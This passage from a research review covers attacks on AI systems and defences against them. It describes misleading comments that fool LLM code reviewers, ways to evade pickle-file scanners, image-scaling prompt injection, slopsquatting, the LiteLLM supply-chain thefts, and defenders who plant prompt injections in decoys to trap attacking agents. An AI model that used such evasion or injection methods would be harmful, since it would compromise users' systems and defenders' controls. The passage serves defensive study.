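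When the prompt firmly stated that the files were free of the flaw, GPT-4o-mini flagged only 3.6% of the flawed files and 2.0% of the repaired ones. The statement made the model flag far fewer files, but it could barely tell the two groups apart with or without it. Some of the alarms on repaired files may have been correct, because a file can contain a second, unrelated flaw. But the models often flagged flawed files for the wrong reason. Alexopoulos and colleagues read the reasons given under a neutral prompt and found that 46% to 71% of them, depending on the model, described some other problem.

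### A test in which comments made little difference

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) studied code review by language models. He wrote 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and prepared versions with no comments, honest comments and several kinds of misleading comments, such as claims that a security team had already approved the code. He tested eight models in 9,366 evaluations.

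The five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws in code without comments, and the three open-source models found 53% to 72%. Misleading comments changed these rates by no more than about 5 percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

The significance test counts only the programs on which a model's result changed. With comments added, DeepSeek Chat missed one flaw that it had found in the bare code and found five that it had previously missed. If comments made no difference, each of these six changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time, so the result could easily be chance.

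The study could still have missed a small effect. If the comments had hidden five flaws and revealed none, the corresponding probability would have been 6.3%, above the usual 5% limit for significance. Thornton regards a change of 5 percentage points as large enough to matter in practice.

He also found an uneven comparison in his own data, like the one that affects the lure percentages in Cloudflare's study. He had tried the three most elaborate kinds of comment on only 30 of the 100 programs. These comments seemed to raise detection by 2 to 11 points when he compared the results with those for all 100 programs without comments. But the 30 included no Java programs, which were the hardest for the models. Without comments, the commercial models had detected 98.0% of the flaws in these 30 programs and 90.5% of those in the other 70. When he compared the same programs with and without comments,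 the difference almost disappeared.

His programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, too short to test whether an LLM overlooks a flaw in a large body of code. He did not measure false alarms either. Above all, he wrote the comments in advance and did not revise them after seeing the models' answers.

### Attackers who revise their text

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *ALIBI* that a fixed code comment fooled four LLM-based detectors in 3% to 17% of cases, while comments revised to suit each detector succeeded in more than 90%. All four detectors used small or older models, so detectors built on current models may be harder to fool.

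Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar contrast in two current developer products, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. They submitted pull requests that put old, publicly known flaws back into isolated copies of real projects. Descriptions based on fixed templates were ineffective and sometimes raised suspicion, but pull requests with descriptions that the researchers revised with an LLM's help passed review in 32 of 33 cases. An attacker can test changes on a private copy of a project's review system, while the real system may have only one chance to catch the change. When the researchers removed the description and had the LLM judge only the code, it detected the flaw again in every affected case.

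These results are consistent with Thornton's, because fixed text mostly failed in all three studies. His experiment suggests that a standard reassuring comment will rarely hide a flaw in a short program, but it gives little reason to expect the same result against an attacker who can test many versions of the comment first.

### Whether to remove comments

Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before the LLM sees the code and calls this trivial but highly effective. Thornton advises against it because comments can help a weaker model understand a program. The table gives the share of flaws that four commercial models found in his tests, including a test in which he supplied findings from static analysis.

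| Model | Misleading comments left in | Comments removed | Static-analysis findings supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.9% | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 92.0% | 91.0% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0% | 89.0% | 96.6% |

The two columns on the right appear to cover more kinds of comment than the first column, including those that Thornton tried only on the 30 easier programs. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little.

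The main evidence against removing comments is that DeepSeek's score fell from 93% to 89%. DeepSeek also scored 89% on the uncommented programs in the main experiment, so this drop may be the same four-point gap, which could easily be chance. The two strongest models in the table scored higher without comments.

The two recommendations also concern different jobs. A malware scanner loses little by deleting comments, because a malware author's assurances have no value as evidence. In code review, an honest developer's comment may explain that another part of the program has already checked some input, and a reviewer who can't see it may raise a false alarm. Deleting comments also doesn't remove every lure. The Skynet text was part of the program's data, so a tool that strips comments would have left it in place.

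Another defense is to run the LLM twice, with and without comments, and report every flaw that either run finds. Thornton measured a 96.1% detection rate for this method, at twice the cost. Wu and Nita-Rotaru had a separate LLM delete only the comments that could not be verified from the visible code, and fewer than 3% of their attacks then succeeded. They tested this filter on comments written to fool unprotected detectors, so an attacker who knew about the filter might do better.

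Telling the LLM to distrust comments is easier but less dependable. In Thornton's tests, models missed 14 flaws when misleading comments were present that they otherwise caught, and such a warning reduced that number to 4. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that similar warnings gave limited protection against tailored comments.

### Giving the LLM findings from static analysis

Thornton's preferred defence is to run static-analysis tools first. These tools check code against rules and report, for example, a possible injection flaw on line 15. He added their findings to the prompt and asked the LLM to verify them. With this defence, detection averaged 96.9%, and the models found 27 of the 57 flaws they had missed when given only the code and misleading comments.

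This was a best case, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis could detect every flaw in the collection. The tools alone could therefore have caught all 100, and adding an LLM meant missing about 3% of them. LLMs are usually added to dismiss the tools' many false alarms, but Thornton did not measure how well the LLM did this.

Real analysers are often wrong, and *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how LLMs deal with these mistakes. The researchers used 916 real C and C++ functions, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version, and ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations. An analyser produced notes on which safety checks each function contained and which it might lack. The researchers then replaced some notes with false ones.

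Correct notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A false assurance that a missing check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. A false alarm about a repaired function never significantly lowered accuracy. The models usually examined the line in question, found the check and dismissed the alarm. They more often accepted an assurance without looking further.

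The models could often have found the error if they had checked the claims. When Liu and Gao told one DeepSeek model to check each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Listing the rejected claims in the prompt for the main audit raised that model's accuracy on functions with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but that gain could be due to chance.

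Thornton's better results with static analysis don't contradict this, because the analysis findings in his study pointed to the actual flaw, while the notes in Liu and Gao's study also listed checks that were present. A reviewing system can safely give the LLM warnings to investigate, but it should verify any claim that something is safe before the LLM relies on it. The system also needs to run the analyser itself, because an attacker can write false test results into a comment.

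### Combining the verdicts

The damage a successful lure can do depends on how the system combines its checks. If the LLM can dismiss alarms from static analysis, an attacker who fools it can cancel a correct alarm. If either check can hold a file, the static alarm stays in place, and a malicious file gets through only if it matches no rule and the LLM also misjudges it. This second arrangement follows the principle of the monotone malware detectors described earlier, in which added content can never lower a score. It would have stopped the sample that Cohen examined if the static rules covered programs that run during installation.

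Holding a file when either static rules or an LLM flags it causes more false alarms. Suppose that static rules wrongly flag 2% of harmless files and the LLM wrongly flags 1%. The combined system could then stop up to 3% of harmless files, or 30,000 in every million. Yet many companies use LLMs to reduce false alarms, and Liu and Gao cite industrial systems in which an LLM removes most of those raised by static analysis.

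A reasonable compromise is to let the LLM dismiss alarms that legitimate software often triggers, as long as it quotes the line of code that makes the file safe and a separate check confirms that line. Alarms that legitimate software rarely triggers, such as those for a disguised program that runs during installation, would still go to a sandbox or a person whatever the LLM concluded.

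## Ordinary software flaws in AI systems

An attacker doesn't need to mislead a model if they can break into the software around it, which prepares the data, loads the parameters, accepts users' requests and controls the hardware. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that conventional attacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical attacks on learning, if the attacker can first get into the system. Musser (2022), in *AI and Security*, suggests that AI researchers pay less attention to conventional flaws because their mathematics is less interesting.

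| Part | What it does | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Data loader | Converts inputs to the form the model expects | A picture that looks different once the software shrinks it |
| Model file | Stores the parameters | A program in the file that runs when someone loads it |
| Library | Supplies ready-made code | Malware under the name of a genuine package |
| Serving software | Checks users' access keys and passes their requests to the model | SQL injection |
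| Plug-in | Lets an LLM use a tool | Text that makes the tool run the attacker's code |
| Hardware and its drivers | Carry out the calculations | Copying a model from unencrypted traffic to a graphics card, which requires physical access |

The plug-in example comes from LangChain, a framework for connecting LLMs to other software. Its arithmetic tool could pass text to a Python function that runs code, so an attacker could submit a program instead of an arithmetic problem.

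The SQL injection was in LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects software to LLMs from many providers. Dholakia and Jaffer report in *Security Update* that the flaw was in the code that checks access keys in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and that version 1.83.7 fixed it.

### Model files that run programs

Python developers have often saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing almost any object. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the object, and a small interpreter inside Python follows them when someone loads the file. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls a function with values taken from the file. Harmless model files use both to rebuild complicated objects.

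An attacker can use the same instructions to run a program:

1. The file makes the interpreter import a function that passes commands to the operating system.
2. It supplies the attacker's command as text.
3. It makes the interpreter call the function with that command, which runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the file.

All this can happen before the model makes its first prediction, so testing its behaviour comes too late. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have publicised the danger since 2011. In early 2024, researchers still found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

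Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, removes this route by storing parameter values as plain data, with no instruction for importing or calling a function. A malicious file can still contain harmful parameters, but it can't run a program unless the loading software has a bug. GGUF, a format often used for LLMs, also restricts files to data.

### Why scanning is weaker than changing the format

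A scanner leaves the dangerous instructions available and tries to detect files that misuse them. Many scanners check files against a list of dangerous function names. Kellas and colleagues evaded two leading scanners with files that either called unlisted functions or called listed ones indirectly.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another way around the scanners. Pickle can refer to a function by a number, which it looks up in a table. A malicious file can change the table first and then call the function by its number, without naming it openly. Of three existing scanners, ModelScan missed all the files that used this trick, PickleScan flagged them, and Fickling failed to scan them. None of the three could scan another group of files, which were packaged so that the scanners looked for the pickle instructions in the wrong place.

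Scanners also raise false alarms, because harmless models may use the same functions as malicious ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25.1%. The sample included 21 files that Hugging Face had already labelled "unsafe"; without them, the rate was about 23%.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that simulates the interpreter and assesses how the file uses each function. In their test, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. But the malicious files represent attacks the researchers already knew about, so a new trick could still get through.

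As a compromise, a restricted loader accepts pickle files but calls only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has used one by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories (shared project folders) that offered models only as pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model this loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load.

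Developers seem to be moving away from pickle. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, while Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier figure includes older repositories, many of which are still in use.

Adding a safe format doesn't help if the software still accepts the unsafe one. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it. Keras, a machine-learning library, added a safe mode for custom code in model files. Smith and Ingram report that attackers could bypass it by supplying a file in an older format, which Keras still loaded the old way.

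### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Many image models accept pictures of only one size, so ordinary code resizes each picture first. If it shrinks a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100, each new pixel replaces a block of 100 old ones. A common method called bilinear interpolation calculates each new pixel from only four of those 100, so the other 96% of the picture has no effect on what the model receives.

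An attacker can take a harmless picture and change only those four pixels in each block. If a block has a brightness of 200 and the attacker sets the four pixels to 0, the new pixel is black. A person looking at the original sees a mostly unchanged block, perhaps with faint speckling. By setting these pixels in every block, the attacker can make the model receive a completely different picture. If the model is an LLM that accepts images, the hidden picture could contain written instructions, making the attack a form of indirect prompt injection.

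The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size, but nothing about the model's parameters. The repair is also in the resizing code. If the software averages all 100 pixels, the new one has a brightness of

(96 × 200 + 4 × 0) / 100 = 192

and still looks bright. Musser notes that sampling more pixels takes longer and makes pictures fuzzier. In 2022, most machine-learning libraries did not use this kind of protection by default.

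### Packages that exist only in an LLM's answer

Coding assistants sometimes tell programmers to install packages that don't exist. An attacker can collect these invented names by querying LLMs, then register one on PyPI or npm, the package registries for Python and JavaScript, and upload malware under it. Any programmer who then follows the same suggestion installs the malware. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

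Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often 16 LLMs invented package names. On average, 5.2% of package references were invented for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live libraries in November.

| Model | Package references that were invented | Answers with an invented package | Answers with no usable code |
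|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per reference but the lowest per answer, partly because it often gave no usable code. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with openly available parameters, did about as well as the commercial ones. Churilov did not test small local models or agents that can look up a package before suggesting it.

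These rates are about a fifth lower than those Churilov first published. The earlier versions counted some correct code as wrong because Python programmers may install a package under one name and import it under another. For example, they install "opencv-python" but import "cv2".

All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registers one of these could reach users of several assistants. But only 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered by November, within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of these packages, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

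An assistant could check that a package exists before recommending it, but this gives little protection once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the wrong names from small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Churilov's rates exclude such cases because he counted a name as invented only if no package used it when the model wrote it. A company can avoid the problem more reliably by letting programmers and agents install only packages it has approved.

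### Two thefts through LiteLLM

Attackers can also put malware in a package that people already trust. They compromised one such package, LiteLLM, twice in 2026. LiteLLM is an attractive target because it often has access to a company's keys for AI services and cloud accounts.

The first attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. According to Akamai (2026), a group called TeamPCP reportedly stole an access token from the Trivy project and used it to alter 76 of the 77 version labels on a Trivy component. Projects that requested a familiar version by one of these labels then received malicious code. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their release process and believe this exposed the credentials used in the attack on their own package.

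On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. Their code searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. The second version placed this code in a file that Python reads every time it starts. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing that version was therefore enough to trigger the theft, even if no program used the package.

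PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads before PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the affected versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but its warning covers anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours. Automated systems may download a package repeatedly, so the download count doesn't measure the number of victims. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

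LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, rebuilt its release process and began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which uses short-lived upload tokens instead of long-lived ones. OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) lists the theft as an AI incident, although the attackers did not need to fool or alter a model.

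These repairs did not prevent the second attack, on 21 October. According to LiteLLM's early explanation, relayed by Help Net Security, the attacker used access tokens stolen from three of its engineers. The attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process and start a release, the second to approve it, and the third to delete records of these actions. Requiring a second person's approval failed because the attacker also controlled the approver's account.

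LiteLLM believed that the tokens came from the logs of an internal copy of its software that was exposed to the internet. In some situations, the coding assistant Claude Code had included a user's token in text that LiteLLM could log. Jensen and Wang (2026) later wrote in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that some of the company's early statements were inaccurate or incomplete, so these details may have changed.

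The malicious version was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. An installer set to ignore releases less than three days old would have skipped it, along with both malicious versions from March. PyPI recommends such a delay, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. It also recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of each package. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March used whatever version was newest.

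A similar attack hit Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, on 17 November. PyPI quarantined the first malicious release after 31 minutes, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded a second one two minutes later, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026).

### What a signature proves

To sign a model or package, its publisher computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. Users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone with access to the private key signed it.

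| Attack | Does checking the signature help? |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces a model file on a download site | Yes, if users know which key to expect |
| Someone uploads a package outside the usual release process, as in March | Yes, if users require a signature from that process |
| Someone makes the official process build malicious code, as in October | No |
| Someone plants a backdoor in the training data before the publisher signs the model | No |

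*The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) recounts how, in October, an attacker pointed LiteLLM's release process at a lookalike source, and the process built, signed and published malware. A record of the software's source would have been more useful than the signature alone. Build records for the Docker image named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the genuine project is "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compared the record with the expected name could have rejected the image, but a person might easily miss the extra hyphen.

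Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or signatures to confirm that a model is authentic, and separate tests for backdoors and malicious code. Those tests should cover the version the company will run. Developers often shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, a step called quantisation. Researchers have built models whose harmful behaviour appears only after this step. A signature on the original file doesn't cover the quantised copy, and tests of the original may miss the backdoor.

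### Knowing what to repair

An inventory of AI components lists the models, data sets and packages in each system, with their versions and preferably their hashes. When someone finds malware in a component, a company can use the inventory to see which systems to check, though the inventory doesn't detect malware itself. Neely asks whether companies could list every system that used LiteLLM and every key they would need to change. Many would have to look beyond the packages they chose themselves, because other tools, including some agent frameworks, can install LiteLLM automatically.

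The inventory also needs to cover what each system can access. The malware in the attack on Microsoft's package tried to steal stored passwords and obtain new cloud tokens. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports a warning from the security company StepSecurity that replacing the stored secrets would not cancel tokens already issued. A company therefore also has to review which systems can request new tokens and what those tokens allow.

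## Using the weaknesses of AI against attackers who use it

An LLM that breaks into computers can fall for misleading text just as an email assistant can. To choose its next step, an attacker's agent has to read the target's web pages, files and error messages, all of which the defender controls. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) therefore describes the agent as an "attack surface for defenders".

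Attackers already use AI agents in real intrusions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr et al., 2026) cites a campaign that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, documented in July 2026. The attacker had accidentally exposed logs and configuration files, which showed an agent called Hermes running on a DeepSeek model. ARTEX, an open-source attack framework, appeared the same month. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu et al., 2026) cites reports from Google and Microsoft that criminals and spies were using ARTEX by late August and sometimes gained privileged access within hours of first targeting a victim.

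### Finding agents among ordinary bots

A honeypot is a decoy computer or service with no legitimate use, so almost anyone who connects to it is an attacker or a scanner. Most of these visitors are simple scripts. To find LLM agents among them, Reworr and Volkov modified a decoy remote-login server (*LLM Agent Honeypot*, 2024). They put instructions for an LLM in the login banner, some files and the output of common commands.

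A simple script can't follow a written instruction or answer a question about a US president, while a person can but needs time to read. In the researchers' own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Most scripts were just as fast, so the honeypot needed a correct response to distinguish an agent from a script and a quick one to distinguish it from a person.

In about three months, decoys at ten internet addresses recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which 8, or about one in a million, came from possible AI agents. One of these visitors had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than 10 seconds and was probably a person who followed the planted instructions. The count also misses any agent that ignored those instructions.

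### Mantis

Mantis goes further and tries to stop the attack. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, designed it for a defender who doesn't know which vulnerability the attacker will exploit or which LLM the agent uses. It works in four steps:

1. Mantis runs a decoy beside the real services, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with an obvious SQL injection flaw.
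2. The agent breaks into the decoy. This suggests that the visitor is hostile, so an ordinary user is unlikely to receive the injected text.
3. The decoy's reply includes hidden instructions. Formatting codes make them invisible on a person's screen, but the agent receives them with the rest of the text.
4. The instructions either send the agent into an endless task, called a tarpit, or make it run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

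The instructions tell the agent that it has nearly succeeded and needs only one more step. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese found that this worked better than telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions, because it fitted the agent's existing task.

The tests of Mantis used three deliberately vulnerable training machines. The attackers were three agent programs running on GPT-4o, two of which also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without Mantis, the agents broke into the machines in 134 of 150 runs (89%). With it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Mantis had its intended effect in about 95% of runs. Results with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku were similar.

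The machines were very easy to break into, so an agent could quickly find the real flaw, which made the test harder for Mantis. Mantis failed mostly when an agent made mistakes in attacking the decoy login page and moved on to the real service before receiving Mantis's instructions.

### Newer models recognise the injected text

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues tested a published injection on five newer ones: Claude Opus 5, two GLM-5.3 models and two DeepSeek-V4 models. The injection was an instruction to report which model the agent was running on, and it belonged to the same family of "important message" injections that Reworr and Volkov had used. No agent gave its model's real name in any of the 30 runs.

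The agents often sent something to the address in the injection, such as an empty message or a made-up name. But every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection during the attack. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could assess, the agent concluded from it that the machine was a honeypot or a trap. The agents kept attacking but also warned their operators.

An injection designed for these models might work better than a published one. Even so, defenders need a higher success rate than attackers, because an attacker can keep trying until one injection works, while a defender wants to stop each intruder. An intruder may recognise the trap after one failed injection.

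### Asking for a name as part of the job

The same researchers had far more success when they made the question part of a service that the agent was trying to use. Their decoy offered passwords and keys through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect LLMs to tools. To open a connection, the agent had to state which model it was running on. It gave the model's real name in 14 of 15 runs, and no agent treated the request as hostile during the attack.

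The decoy also required a written explanation before releasing the keys. Models differ in their wording and layout, so the researchers broke each agent's text into sequences of two to five characters and compared the frequencies of these sequences with those in samples from known models. Across 15 models and two decoys, the agent's stated name and writing style together identified the right model 90% to 92% of the time.

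Attackers can tell an agent to lie about which model it is. When the researchers instructed six models to give a false name, the name a model gave correctly identified it only 8% of the time, down from 95%. Its writing style still identified it 77% of the time.

Other tests identified the software around the LLM. A decoy can leave a request unanswered and time how long the agent's software waits before giving up. It can also offer a password that some programs shorten, to hide part of it, before the LLM sees it. If the agent later tries to log in with the shortened password, the defender learns how the agent's software handles secrets. These methods correctly identified which of four programs the agent was using in 92% of runs.

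This information can help defenders connect attacks that use the same tools, but it doesn't stop an attack or identify the person behind it. A small deployment of the decoy on the internet has recorded real attack attempts, one of which the decoy attributed to DeepSeek-V4.1.

### Wasting the attacker's time and money

Mantis's tarpit is an endless fake file system. Each time the agent opens a folder, the software creates more folders with tempting names and repeats the instruction to keep searching. In the 2024 tests, no agent left the tarpit after entering it.

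The defender can make each folder listing thousands of lines long, because most commercial LLMs charge by the amount of text they process. The cost depends heavily on how much of its history the agent sends back to the LLM. If each listing has *L* tokens and the agent resends all the earlier ones, *n* rounds use

*L* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens of input. With 10,000 tokens per listing, 100 rounds would use 50.5 million tokens, or about $101 at an assumed price of $2 per million. An agent that sends only the latest listing would use 1 million tokens and spend $2. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese saw the same contrast in their tests, where an agent that repeated its recent results cost more to run than one that summarised them. A spending limit would cap the loss, and an attacker using a stolen account would pay nothing. The delay may therefore be worth more to the defender than the expense.

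Fixed tricks distract newer agents only briefly. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such tricks on six LLMs and found that the tricks affected, on average, fewer than 4 of an agent's first 20 steps. Agents noticed inconsistencies and went back to the real target.

AgentSnare builds its decoy as the agent explores. If the agent tries to open a configuration file that doesn't exist yet, a small LLM writes one, perhaps with the address of a fake database. Ordinary software records each invented detail so that later answers agree with it. To train the small LLM, Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker's response to several possible decoys and selected the one that best kept the attacker engaged.

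In a test of decoys, agents running on four AI models attacked 15 web applications with real flaws. The decoys absorbed 49.9% of the agents' actions, and 89.5% of the agents' claims of success were based on fake evidence. None of the 60 pairings of model and application led to a real break-in within three attempts. But the other half of the actions went outside the decoys, and the real flaws remained reachable throughout.

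### Moving the attacker to a copy

Roh and colleagues prevented that by moving suspected attackers to an isolated copy of the application. Before any attack, an LLM reads the application's source code and plans decoy pages, fake passwords and a list of places where an attack is likely. While the application is running, ordinary software monitors each visitor. Anyone who opens a decoy page, uses a fake password or attacks one of the listed places is sent to the copy from then on.

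| Attacker and targets | Real break-ins, no defence | Real break-ins, with defence | Attacks that worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications used in the design | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 12 |

ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and only 31 of its 40 defended runs on the older applications were valid. A zero from so few runs still leaves room for failures. If *n* runs produce no break-ins, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the break-in rate is

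1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

which is 16.8% for the 20 new applications.

The agents' exploits often still worked, but against the wrong machine. The software typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests. Across two versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, sometimes in the same report that called another item a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

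Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with one that blocks visitors it identifies as attackers, so the copy may have added little protection beyond blocking. Each simulated attacker also kept one identity throughout, but a real one could change its internet address and return as a new visitor.

### Honest agents that take the bait

A smaller experiment did separate the effect of a decoy from that of an ordinary repair. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a service that leaked a real access key and let a small LLM attack it 20 times in each of three set-ups.

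| Set-up | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| The service leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The leak is closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A fake key replaces the real one, and using it cuts off the visitor | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak was enough to prevent every theft. The fake key also let a defender detect the intruder, and then investigate the intruder or protect other systems. The fake key's position mattered too. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi put decoys beside the real leak, and another small model ignored them and took the real key.

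Honeypots rely on the assumption that legitimate users have no reason to touch the bait, but this may not hold for legitimate agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent found the fake key, used it instead of its own valid one and lost access. He used only small models, so the trial doesn't show how often this would happen with better ones. He recommends temporary penalties, such as the 15-minute block in his own system.

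The risk is greater when a visitor can't tell that something has gone wrong. In Roh's system, a customer mistaken for an attacker would stay on the copy and might place orders that never reached the real shop. A program that followed links on the protected applications never triggered the switch to the copy in 117 runs, but it did not log in, search or upload files as customers do. Injected text could also trap a search assistant or an authorised security tester's agent. Mantis reduces this risk by waiting until a visitor exploits a decoy, although an authorised tester would do that too.

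### Attackers who expect decoys

Attackers can use the same defences against prompt injection that protect office assistants. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a filter in which an ordinary LLM finds and removes injected instructions before an agent reads them. GPT-4.1 did this well, even though injections succeeded 55% of the time against an unprotected agent running on the same model. If an attacker filtered a target's replies this way, Mantis's instructions might never reach the agent. The filter would probably do less against a decoy made up only of fake files and passwords, because such a decoy contains no instructions to remove.

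An attacker can also teach the agent to recognise decoys. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (*Rouxii*, 2026) gave an attacking agent a list of known signs of three open-source honeypots and explained what they meant. The agent's rate of correct identification rose from 19% to 97%, and it wrongly called the real service a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. The signs appeared about equally often with and without the list, but the agent rarely understood them without it.

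These honeypots have well-documented flaws, so a custom decoy should be harder to recognise. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent that recognises a honeypot can decide the machine isn't worth further effort. It can also attack the honeypot. Cordeiro and colleagues disabled one without triggering its basic health check and made another give out false data, so defenders need to isolate and update their decoys like any other exposed software.

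### Striking back at the attacker's machine

A defender who records an intruder's actions or sends it through fake folders acts only on their own computers. Mantis can instead make the attacking agent open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. In the 2024 tests, this worked slightly more reliably than the tarpit because the agent had to obey only once.

A counterattack also raises legal questions that a tarpit largely avoids. Many countries make it a crime to access a computer without permission, and being attacked doesn't generally give the victim that permission. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a counterattack could damage a hospital's server or a stranger's laptop. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese acknowledged the legal and ethical problems and tested the method only on machines set up for the purpose. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues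 later described such methods as a form of "hack-back" that is not generally applicable.

Some ways of wasting an attacker's resources come close to a counterattack. The Mantis paper suggests making an agent try to crack hashes of random passwords, which would use the processor of the attacker's machine, or of a machine the attacker has hijacked from someone else. A defender who only delays the agent avoids this problem. An attacker can also run the agent in a sandbox, which would limit what a counterattack could control.

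### Hiding web traffic from an eavesdropper's model

Defenders can also use adversarial examples against an attacker's model. The Tor network hides which websites a person visits by encrypting traffic and sending it through several relays. An eavesdropper on the person's connection can still see the number, direction and timing of the packets. In website fingerprinting, the eavesdropper trains a model on recorded visits to known sites and uses it to recognise later visits to those sites.

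The defender changes the traffic so that the attacker's model identifies the wrong site. As with malware, some edits are impossible. Removing packets would break the page, but the defender can add dummy packets or delay real ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) describes early methods that used dummy packets to push a model towards an incorrect site.

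In *Mockingbird* (2019), the extra packets from ordinary adversarial changes increased bandwidth use by 62%, so a page that normally takes 1,000 packets would need about 620 more if all were the same size. The protection largely disappeared when the eavesdropper retrained on the altered traffic, which is adversarial training used to the attacker's benefit. Three models trained this way recognised sites with 91%, 97% and 91% accuracy. Tor's software is public, so an eavesdropper can run the same defence and collect as many examples as needed.

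Mockingbird changes traffic in random directions to give a retrained model less of a pattern to learn. *AWA* (2020) reports that it reduced the accuracy of a leading fingerprinting model to 35.2% while adding almost 56% to bandwidth. The same paper cites two methods that add less bandwidth. BANP reduced that model's accuracy to 8% with 11.11% more bandwidth, and DFD reduced it to about 7.29% with 14.26% more. The tests differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, and a method gives lasting protection only if accuracy stays low after the eavesdropper retrains the model.

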